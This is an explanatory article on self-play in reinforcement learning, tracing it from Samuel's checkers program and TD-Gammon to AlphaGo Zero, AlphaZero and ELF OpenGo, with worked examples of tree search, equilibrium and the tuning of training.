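# Self-play in reinforcement learning: from AlphaGo Zero to games with hidden information

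## What is learning from self-play, and what makes one game harder than another?

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or earlier copies of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Arthur Samuel used a form of self-play for checkers in the 1950s. The method became famous through AlphaGo Zero, a program presented by the company DeepMind in 2017 that learned the board game Go without any human games to copy. Other researchers have used self-play for poker, board games with concealed pieces, and video games. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) credit it with strategies beyond human expertise in several games, but note that it needs a lot of computing power and risks settling on inferior strategies.

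### Learning a game from its results

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The position on the board is the state. The learning program, or agent, observes the state and picks a move, and at the end of the game it receives a reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A policy is the rule that gives each legal move a probability. The value of a position is the expected final result given how both sides will play from there, so the same position may be a win between professionals and a toss-up between beginners.

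Go has too many positions to store the right move for each one. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, estimates about 150 moves per game and about 250 choices per move, which gives a game tree of roughly 10^360 nodes. Go programs therefore use a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the board as input and returns move probabilities, a value estimate, or both. Each training example pairs an input with a target output, and training adjusts the weights slightly to move the network's output towards the target. After enough examples, the network also gives sensible outputs for positions that were not in its training data.

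The examples have to come from somewhere. DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, started from about 30 million moves by strong human players on an online server, as Dean recounts. A self-play program makes its own examples in a loop of four steps:

1. **Play.** The current network chooses the moves for both sides, with enough randomness that the games differ.
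2. **Record.** The program stores the positions, the moves and the final result of each game.
3. **Train.** The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the value estimates fit the results better and the policy favours the moves that worked.
4. **Replace.** The adjusted network takes over as the player, and the loop starts again.

In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. This keeps the match near even at every level of skill, without anyone having to find a suitable teacher. Even matches are more informative than lopsided ones. A beginner who only ever plays a master loses whatever they try, and so learns little from the results about which moves were good. In information theory, the result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits on average. But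 self-play has no outside standard, so if neither copy ever steers the game into some kind of position, the network gets no examples of it.

### From checkers to Go

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as mobility. Samuel's early attempts to have one program learn while playing both sides had little success, so he split it into two players. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. Beta copied Alpha's scoring system whenever Alpha won. After Alpha lost three times, the program usually set Alpha's most important weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. In 8 or 10 hours of machine time, the program learned to play better checkers than Samuel. He had supplied the list of 38 candidate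 features and fixed by hand the rule that having more pieces is good, and he remarked that with the sign of that rule reversed, the program would only have become better at giving its pieces away.

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, a race game with dice, needed much less help. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that started from random weights. For each roll, the program scored every legal move and chose the one with the best expected outcome for the side to move. It played very badly at first, and some early games lasted thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a human game.

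TD-Gammon used temporal difference learning to assign credit for the result among the moves in a game. This method compares successive predictions. If the network's estimate is Y(t) before a move and Y(t+1) after it, the weights change in proportion to Y(t+1) − Y(t), which shifts the earlier estimate towards the later one. After the last move, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). Information about who won therefore passes back from the end of the game towards the opening.

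A network given only the raw board as input and trained on 200,000 games matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. (Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies* gives the number as 300,000.) Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, so the stronger versions did not learn from self-play alone. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost by a single point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. Forty games with dice are too few to rank two players that close. The program's effect on expert play is better evidence of its strength. It rated a different way of playing certain opening rolls higher, and within a few years tournament players had almost entirely stopped using the move they had preferred for 30 years.

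More than two decades passed before self-play from scratch worked as well in Go. Tesauro had already named several of the obstacles. Dice push the players into varied positions, whereas in a game without chance the two copies might explore only a narrow range and settle on "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Dice also help even random games end, and they make the value of a position change smoothly from one position to the next. In backgammon, simple rules of thumb such as "exposed pieces are bad" are enough to beat a typical human beginner, but in Go the worth of a stone depends on the stones around it. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Go programs stayed around amateur strength for years. In 2006 they improved strongly with a new kind of tree search, which samples lines of play instead of trying them all, and adding deep neural networks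 later enabled them to beat the champions.

### Four properties of a game

Games of similar size can call for different self-play methods. Plaat gives about 10^170 positions for Go and, at the upper end of the estimates, 10^161 for no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, yet the two games need different methods. Four other properties matter more than size in making a game hard to learn through self-play.

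Games differ first in whether the players can see everything. Zhang and colleagues define a game of perfect information as one in which only one player moves at a time and every player knows the current state and all past moves. All other games have imperfect information, including those with simultaneous moves, because players can't see what the others are about to do. The game states that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move form an information set. In two-player hold'em, for example, a player who has seen only their own two cards before any betting cannot tell which of 1,225 possible hands the opponent holds.

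A game's difficulty also depends on how many players there are and whether their interests are strictly opposed. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so the players have nothing to negotiate. Finally, some games proceed in turns, while others run in real time, where the agent must keep acting as the situation changes.

| Game | Information | Players | Interests | Timing |
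|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | All visible | 2 | Strictly opposed | Turns |
| Poker (hold'em) | Opponents' cards hidden | 2, or up to a full table | Strictly opposed with 2 players | Turns |
| Stratego | Ranks of enemy pieces hidden | 2 | Strictly opposed | Turns |
| StarCraft II (one on one) | Much of the map hidden | 2 | Strictly opposed | Real time |
| Dota 2 | Much of the map hidden | 2 teams of 5 | Opposed between teams, shared within them | Real time |
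| Diplomacy | Board visible, orders and private talks hidden | 7 | Mixed, with shifting alliances | Simultaneous turns |

Stratego is a board game between two armies whose pieces show their rank only to their owner. StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games. In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army, and in Dota 2, teams of heroes attack each other's base. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and fight over a map of Europe. The one-on-one forms of poker and StarCraft are zero-sum, although Plaat classes both games as non-zero-sum.

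### Equilibrium and exploitability

When the result of a game depends on an unknown opponent, "play as well as possible" needs a definition. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to illustrate the usual one. Each entry below is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the other player receives the negative of that amount.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
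| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If an opponent plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, Rock earns 0 on average against them, Paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼, and Scissors earns −½ + ¼ = −¼. Paper is the best response, meaning the strategy that does best against that fixed opponent. The opponent's exploitability is the amount a best response wins per game beyond what equilibrium play would allow. Equilibrium play allows zero here, so the exploitability is ¼. A player who always chooses Rock has an exploitability of 1.

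A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies and u₁ and u₂ are their average payoffs, this means that u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(σ, σ₂) for every other strategy σ of player 1, and likewise for player 2. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely, and its exploitability is zero. Games with hidden information often require players to randomise, whereas a perfect-information game always has an optimal strategy without any randomness, as Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*.

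In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players alternate seats. Let v be the first player's average payoff when both sides play the equilibrium, so the second player gets −v. Suppose Anna moves first and plays her equilibrium strategy, while Ben tries something else. By the definition of equilibrium, Ben cannot gain from the change, so he gets at most −v on average. Since the payoffs sum to zero, Anna gets at least v. When they swap seats, the same reasoning gives her at least −v, so her average total over the two games is at least zero, whatever Ben does.

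It also doesn't matter which equilibrium she has found, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, as Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) show. The drawback of this safety is that the equilibrium player does not try to exploit weak opponents. Playing Rock, Paper and Scissors with probability one-third each only breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays Rock. In more complex games, however, opponents do make mistakes that lose them money against an equilibrium strategy, as Brown and Sandholm note in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019).

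With a third player, the argument fails because "Ben cannot gain" no longer implies "Anna cannot lose". A reckless bet by Ben may cost him money and also drive Anna out of a pot that Clara then wins. The argument fails even though the payoffs still sum to zero. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that any two-player game with partly shared interests becomes a three-player zero-sum game once we add a dummy player who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs.

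Players may also fail to coordinate on the same equilibrium, as Brown and Sandholm illustrate with the Lemonade Stand Game. Each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but infinitely many arrangements are evenly spaced. If each player separately computes an equilibrium and takes their own place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced, and someone will want to move.

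A program can still play well without the guarantee. Brown and Sandholm used self-play to train Pluribus for six-player poker, where their method has not been proven to reach an equilibrium, and the program beat elite professionals. They aimed to beat strong humans consistently, because no theoretical definition of good play seemed convincing for that many players.

### Why a high rating can hide a weakness

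Researchers usually report an agent's strength as an Elo rating, a number fitted to players' past results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out that only the differences matter, so adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction.

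A rating summarises an agent's results against the opponents it has met, while exploitability measures how badly it would do against the worst opponent it could meet. A player who always chooses Paper will have the highest rating in a pool where most of the others favour Rock, but its exploitability is still 1, because a player who always chooses Scissors beats it every time. A single rating rests on the assumption that skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) traces Elo's failures to the circular part of the results, which the rating averages away. In a three-agent example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), agent C wins most of its comparisons with both A and B, while A does so only with B, yet Elo gives A and C the same rating.

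How much this matters depends on the game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes chess, shogi and Go as mostly transitive and cites cycles in StarCraft II and Dota 2. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* also cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess.

Measuring exploitability directly would settle the matter, but computing it exactly is nearly infeasible in large games, according to *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a Chinese chess program. Researchers can instead freeze an agent and search for an opponent that beats it. Any such opponent's winnings set a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the search finds none, the agent may be sound, or the search may have been too weak.

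## How does AlphaGo Zero get better from its own games?

AlphaGo Zero runs the four-step loop of play, record, train and replace, but adds a search to the first step. The network suggests moves, the search looks ahead to test them, and the network then trains on the corrected suggestions.

The original AlphaGo trained its policy without search. As Dean describes, its policy network first learned to copy human moves, and won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program. A policy gradient method then improved the network through self-play, making its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After more than a million games, the network beat Pachi 85% of the time. But this method rewards every move of a won game, including the bad ones, while a search can evaluate each move separately.

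### One network with two outputs

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues set out the algorithm in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). A single neural network with weights θ, written (p, v) = f_θ(s), takes a position s and returns move probabilities p and a value v. The input consists of 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Sixteen mark each player's stones in the last eight positions, and one gives the colour to move. The network needs the history because the rules of Go forbid repeating a position.

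The output p contains 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. The output v lies between −1 and +1 and estimates the final result for the player to move. Before training, the weights are random, so both outputs are meaningless.

### How the search chooses a move

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of likely continuations from the current position, the root. Each branch, or edge, is a legal move. For each edge, the program stores a visit count N, an average value Q and a prior probability P, which is the network's first opinion of the move. N and Q start at zero. One simulation has three stages:

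1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. **Evaluate.** The network looks at this position once. Its p supplies the priors for the next moves, and its v supplies the value.
3. **Back up.** The program adds one visit to every edge on the path and updates each average Q with the new value. The sign changes from one level to the next, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

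The score in the first stage is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average value of all simulations that played move a in position s.
- P(s, a) is the network's prior for that move.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and Σ_b N(s, b) adds up the visits to all legal moves b in the position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

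The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior probability from the network and few visits so far. Each visit to a move increases the denominator and shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it. The priors therefore determine where the simulations go early in the search, and the average values do so later.

After 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts at the root into a policy π. In the simplest case, each move's probability is its share of the visits, though a temperature setting can shift more probability to the most-visited moves. The program then picks its move from π. Visit counts are more reliable than Q because a high average from two visits may be a fluke, while a move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high.

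### A small search worked by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves and c = 1. Suppose also that each move returns the same value on every visit, which keeps the arithmetic short. In a real search, later visits usually go deeper and return different values.

| Move | Prior P | Value returned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The network favours A, but B leads to better positions. In the first simulation no move has any visits, so all three scores are zero, and we break the tie by choosing A, which has the highest prior. By the third simulation A has two visits. Its score is 0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 3 ≈ 0.38, while B's is 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1 ≈ 0.42, so the search tries B for the first time and gets an estimate of its value.

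| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.17 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.22 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.24 | B | 2, 5, 0 |
| 8 | 0.629 | 0.632 | 0.26 | B | 2, 6, 0 |

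The visit shares are π = (0.25, 0.75, 0), compared with priors of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Choosing moves according to the priors would give an average value of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.18. Choosing according to π gives 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.40. The search never tried C, and with these numbers it would first try it on the 33rd simulation.

### What the network learns from a finished game

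When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules. For every position it stores the search policy π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second is −Σ_a π_a log p_a, which is smallest when p equals π. The third is c times the sum of the squares of all the weights. It keeps the weights small so that the network does not memorise chance patterns in its data. This c is a different constant from the one in the search.

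In the example, the second term starts at 1.03 and would fall to 0.56 if p matched π exactly. A network usually computes its probabilities from one raw score per move, and training changes each score in proportion to π − p. This difference is −0.35 for A, +0.45 for B and −0.10 for C, so training makes B more likely and A and C less likely. It also changes p in similar positions.

Training moves the value v toward the game's result, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If v was 0.1 and the player won, the squared error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training raises v. One result is weak evidence, because a player can lose from a good position through a later mistake. But over many games, the squared error is lowest when v equals the average result. If players win 70% of games from similar positions, v will settle near 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

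### Why this makes the program stronger

Silver and colleagues describe the algorithm as approximate policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating the value of a policy and using the estimates to find a better one. In AlphaGo Zero, the search supplies the better policy. Search makes a large difference even after training: the final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without any lookahead, and 5,185 with search. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this gap to the long lookahead, which corrects the trained network's inevitable errors.

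The search relies on the network's values, though, so if v overrates some kind of position, the search will favour moves that lead to it. The games continue to the end, where the rules determine the winner, and repeated losses from such positions lower v for them. This corrects only the mistakes that the self-play opponent exploits.

The network compresses the results of millions of searches into one set of weights. The next search starts with better priors and values, so the same 1,600 simulations produce stronger moves, which become the network's next training targets.

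### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same idea under the name expert iteration. A slow expert, the tree search, finds good moves in individual positions, and a fast apprentice, the neural network, learns to imitate them. The improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. In ordinary imitation learning, the apprentice stops improving once it reaches the expert's level, but here the expert improves too. How fast they improve depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how much of that gap the apprentice can close by learning.

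They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. On a 9 by 9 board, they began with an MCTS that used 10,000 simulations per move and no network. After training on its moves, the apprentice could play about as well as the search without looking ahead, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the apprentice guided the search, the combination won 97% of games against the original search. A search with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56%.

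The experiments also support training on visit counts. One apprentice network learned only which move the search chose, while another learned the share of visits each move received. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly equal, so the network can concentrate on positions where the choice matters more.

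Anthony and colleagues then compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, the policy gradient method used in the original AlphaGo. Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster, and its results varied little over five runs. They suggest that the search prevents overfitting to the current opponent because it considers several replies to each move. Their final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations. They could not obtain the newer MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board.

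AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training as the Hex program. It also learned to estimate the value of positions from games played with search, whereas the Hex program learned from games its apprentice played against itself without search, which took much less computation to produce.

### What theory guarantees and what it does not

Exact policy iteration is guaranteed not to make a policy worse from any position against a fixed opponent. It finds the policy's true value in every position, then chooses the move with the highest value in each. In a finite game such as Go, it would also reach perfect play if both sides improved together. After one round, both sides would play perfectly in positions one move from the end. The values of those positions would then be correct, so the next round would make play perfect two moves from the end, and so on back to the empty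 board.

AlphaGo Zero has only estimates of these values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that lookahead is guaranteed to improve a policy steadily when it uses the policy's true value, but not when it uses an arbitrary approximation. If the estimates are bad enough, the search can recommend a worse move than the network did.

With too few simulations, search can make the policy worse even when every value is exact. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, give an example of three moves with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. Choosing moves according to the priors gives an average value of 0.2. A search that simulates only the two most probable moves finds a value of 0 for both, and choosing either one gives 0. The selection rule above would also try those two moves first, so after two simulations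 the target for the best move would be zero and training would make that move less likely. Danihelka and colleagues designed a variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, to avoid this. They found that the original AlphaZero works well with many simulations.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain what the visit counts approximate. They show that the counts track the policy y that maximises

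Σ_a Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

where the first part is the average value of the policy and KL(P, y) measures how far it departs from the priors. The factor λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the total number of simulations N grows, so the search relies more and more on the values it has found. For the example with moves A, B and C, the exact solution after eight simulations is about (0.30, 0.66, 0.04), close to the visit shares of (0.25, 0.75, 0) except that C keeps a small probability. If the ideal policy stays fixed during the search, the two differ for any move by at most (k − 1)/(k + N), where k is the number of legal moves. (The count here includes one extra visit per move.) With 362 moves and 1,600 simulations, that still allows a difference of 0.18.

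The original 2006 proof that MCTS finds the best move given unlimited simulations is incomplete, as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) show in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They prove convergence for a version whose exploration bonus grows as t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), where t is the total number of visits and s is the number of visits to the move in question. AlphaGo Zero's bonus grows as t^(1/2)/s, a similar form that they did not analyse.

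*On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the whole loop of exploring, improving and learning leads to the equilibrium value. Its worked case replaces the neural network with nearest neighbours, which estimates the value of a position from the most similar stored positions. Getting within an error of ε takes on the order of ε^−(d+4) steps, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a position. With d = 10, halving the error multiplies this bound by 2^14, or 16,384. The bound grows too quickly with d to be useful for a board with 361 points.

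AlphaGo Zero's strength and the stability of its training are therefore experimental results. Silver and colleagues saw smooth progress, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that researchers had expected from earlier work on self-play.

### The two AlphaGo Zero runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from random weights. The second run used a network with twice as many residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their output to their input.

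| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

In the three-day run, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. After 19 hours its play took account of which groups of stones could survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, surprisingly late.

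After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's rating passed that of AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, the two programs played 100 games under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time each. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee reflects a better network as well as a better way of training it. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the network's design by training four designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. They tested two features that AlphaGo Lee lacked. Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value in one network added about another 600.

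In a second comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict human moves from KGS, an online Go server, and tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. It was also stronger at first, but with search added to both, the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours and ended up far ahead. Predicting an expert's move is evidently a different skill from finding the best one. The self-play network may also have judged positions better. In the paper's table, its mean squared error in predicting who won the professional games is 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network, although the main text gives the human-trained network the lower error.

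AlphaGo Master started from human games and beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but kept AlphaGo's handmade input features and its rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end to evaluate a position. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for forty days reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. The 327-point gap between Zero and Master corresponds to an expected win rate of about 87%, close to the 89 games out of 100 that Zero won in their longer match. Because the two programs also differ in input features and rollouts, these results don't show how much starting from human games helped or hurt Master.

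### AlphaZero

Go suits this kind of network because its patterns mean the same thing almost anywhere on the board and a game normally ends in a win or a loss. In chess and shogi (Japanese chess), some pieces can cross the whole board in one move, some rules depend on the square, and games can end in draws. Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed the method's adaptations to Go and called the more general version AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

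| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the value | Chance of winning | Expected result, with a draw counting as 0 |
| Symmetries of the board | Trains on eight rotated and reflected versions of each position | Not used |
| Network that plays the training games | Best so far, replaced after a test match | Always the latest |
| Search settings | Tuned for Go | Shared by all games, apart from exploration noise |

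AlphaZero still needs the exact rules. It uses them to generate the positions in its search, find the legal moves and score finished games.

The researchers trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, with 800 simulations per move. In the 2017 experiments, training took 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. AlphaZero's rating passed that of the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours, and that of the champion shogi program Elmo in less than two. These times depended on 5,000 AI chips generating games in parallel.

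The team repeated the matches for the final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018).

| Game | Opponent | 2017 match, 100 games | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% won |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% won |

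The second chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish is better evidence than the first, in which both programs had a fixed minute per move. In the second, they had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as in the championship it had won. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings. Silver and colleagues report similar performance in all independent training runs, so the result did not depend on one lucky run.

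The Go result suggests that AlphaZero did not need the symmetries, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as much data from the same games. But the changes were not tested separately, and AlphaZero also trained on batches twice as large as AlphaGo Zero's.

Chess programs had long used alpha-beta search, which assumes the best play by both sides and skips moves that cannot affect the outcome. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won even with a tenth of the thinking time. It could examine far fewer positions because its network picked out the promising moves. Silver and colleagues also suggest that MCTS is less affected by a network's errors than alpha-beta search is. Alpha-beta search passes the best value up the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. MCTS averages many evaluations, so their errors tend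 to cancel out.

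## What had to be tuned to keep AlphaGo Zero-style training converging?

The loss and the search rule leave about a dozen settings open, such as how much randomness to add to the moves and how many old games to keep. These settings matter because the network helps to produce the targets it learns from. A bad network plays bad games, which then train the next network, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a bad network doesn't affect its training data.

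DeepMind reported smooth progress and did not release its code or networks. The most detailed public account of what can go wrong comes from Facebook's AI researchers, who built a copy. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019) describes a training run on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) that produced about 20 million games in 16 days. By the end of the run, the network won about 60% of its games against an earlier prototype, which had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to 0.

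### Three ways the loop can fail

In self-play, a network's errors can distort its own training data. Early in ELF's run, the network overestimated White's chances, so it resigned too early when it played Black. This gave White more wins and made the stored games more alike. The value loss, which is the error in predicting the winner, dipped because the winner had become easier to guess, though a falling loss usually means that a network is learning. Tian and colleagues corrected the problem by training on equal numbers of games won by Black and by White. The value loss then rose again and stayed roughly flat after that, while the network kept getting stronger. A flat value loss is normal in self-play because the results of even matches stay hard to predict.

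Self-play games can also become too alike even when none are resigned, as Tesauro warned about games without dice. The training loss then falls on familiar positions, but play elsewhere does not improve. Tian and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they extended their run with very small weight changes. Strength barely rose and became unstable, perhaps because successive networks, and therefore their games, were almost identical.

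Finally, a network can forget how to handle positions that no longer come up, and the usual rating curve may not show this. ELF's self-play Elo compared each saved network only with the one before it and added up the differences, so the curve rose as long as each network beat its predecessor. A second rating, based on a tournament among all the saved networks, fell between training steps 300,000 and 400,000, but the self-play Elo did not show the decline. Comparing networks twice as often also inflated the Elo curve. ELF's handling of ladders, the long capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero learned late, was similarly unstable. It got worse after each cut in the learning rate, then recovered, and the network still made mistakes with ladders late in training.

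The main published settings differ between the three programs:

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero (2017) | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Replay window | 500,000 games | Not published | 500,000 games |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| New Go games per training step | 7 (three-day run) | 30 | 13 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.2 to 0.0002 | 0.01 to 0.0001 |
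| Win rate a new network needs | 55% | No test | No test |

### Keeping the games varied

A move with a very low prior gets no visits, so its training target is zero and its prior falls further. To break this circle, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors at the root of every search during self-play:

P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

Here p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and η is a set of random probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter α sets how evenly the noise spreads over the moves. AlphaGo Zero used α = 0.03, so in an average draw only about two of Go's 362 moves receive more than a tenth of the noise, and most receive almost none.

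Suppose a move has a prior of 0.0001 and the best move found so far has a value of 0.5. With c = 1, the search first tries the low-prior move when its bonus, P · √n, exceeds about 0.5, which takes about 25 million simulations. If the move receives a tenth of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.025 and the search tries it after about 400 simulations. Later visits depend mostly on the value the search finds, so a bad move gets few. Too much noise would waste simulations and put more bad moves into the training targets.

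AlphaZero scaled α in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves, using 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. A chess position has about 35 legal moves. With Go's α of 0.03, one of those moves would usually receive most of the noise, whereas 0.3 spreads the noise over roughly as many moves as in Go.

The move temperature τ adds variety after the search. The program picks each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count. In the small search earlier, A had two visits and B had six. With τ = 1, the program plays A 25% of the time. With τ = 0.5, it plays A 10% of the time, and as τ approaches zero it always plays B. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of a game and a value close to zero afterwards. The early randomness leads to different positions, and the later moves have fewer random blunders, so the result is better evidence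 of who was ahead. The paper does not make clear whether the low temperature also applied to the training targets. ELF trained on the plain visit shares for every move.

The constant c in the search rule also controls exploration, and neither DeepMind paper gave its value. Tian and colleagues tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5 in a shortened training run, and 1.5 clearly worked best. A low value makes the search explore too few alternatives, while a high value spreads the simulations over so many moves that the search stays shallow.

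Running more simulations per move gives better training targets but produces fewer games in the same time. With too few simulations, the search can recommend a worse policy than the network's own, as in the three-move example from Danihelka and colleagues. AlphaZero used half as many simulations per move as AlphaGo Zero and still learned well. After ELF's training ended, doubling the simulations during play still added about 200 Elo points, so search was still correcting many of the trained network's choices.

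### How much data to keep and how often to reuse it

AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions at random from its latest 500,000 games, called the replay window. The three-day run produced that many games in about seven hours. A small window lets the network forget older kinds of position and overfit, learning the peculiarities of a few games instead of general patterns, while a large one keeps training it on the moves of much weaker players. ELF used the same window size, and its window usually held games from more than 25 different networks. Tian and colleagues also set a minimum number of stored games, because otherwise training often started on very few games and the network overfitted before more arrived.

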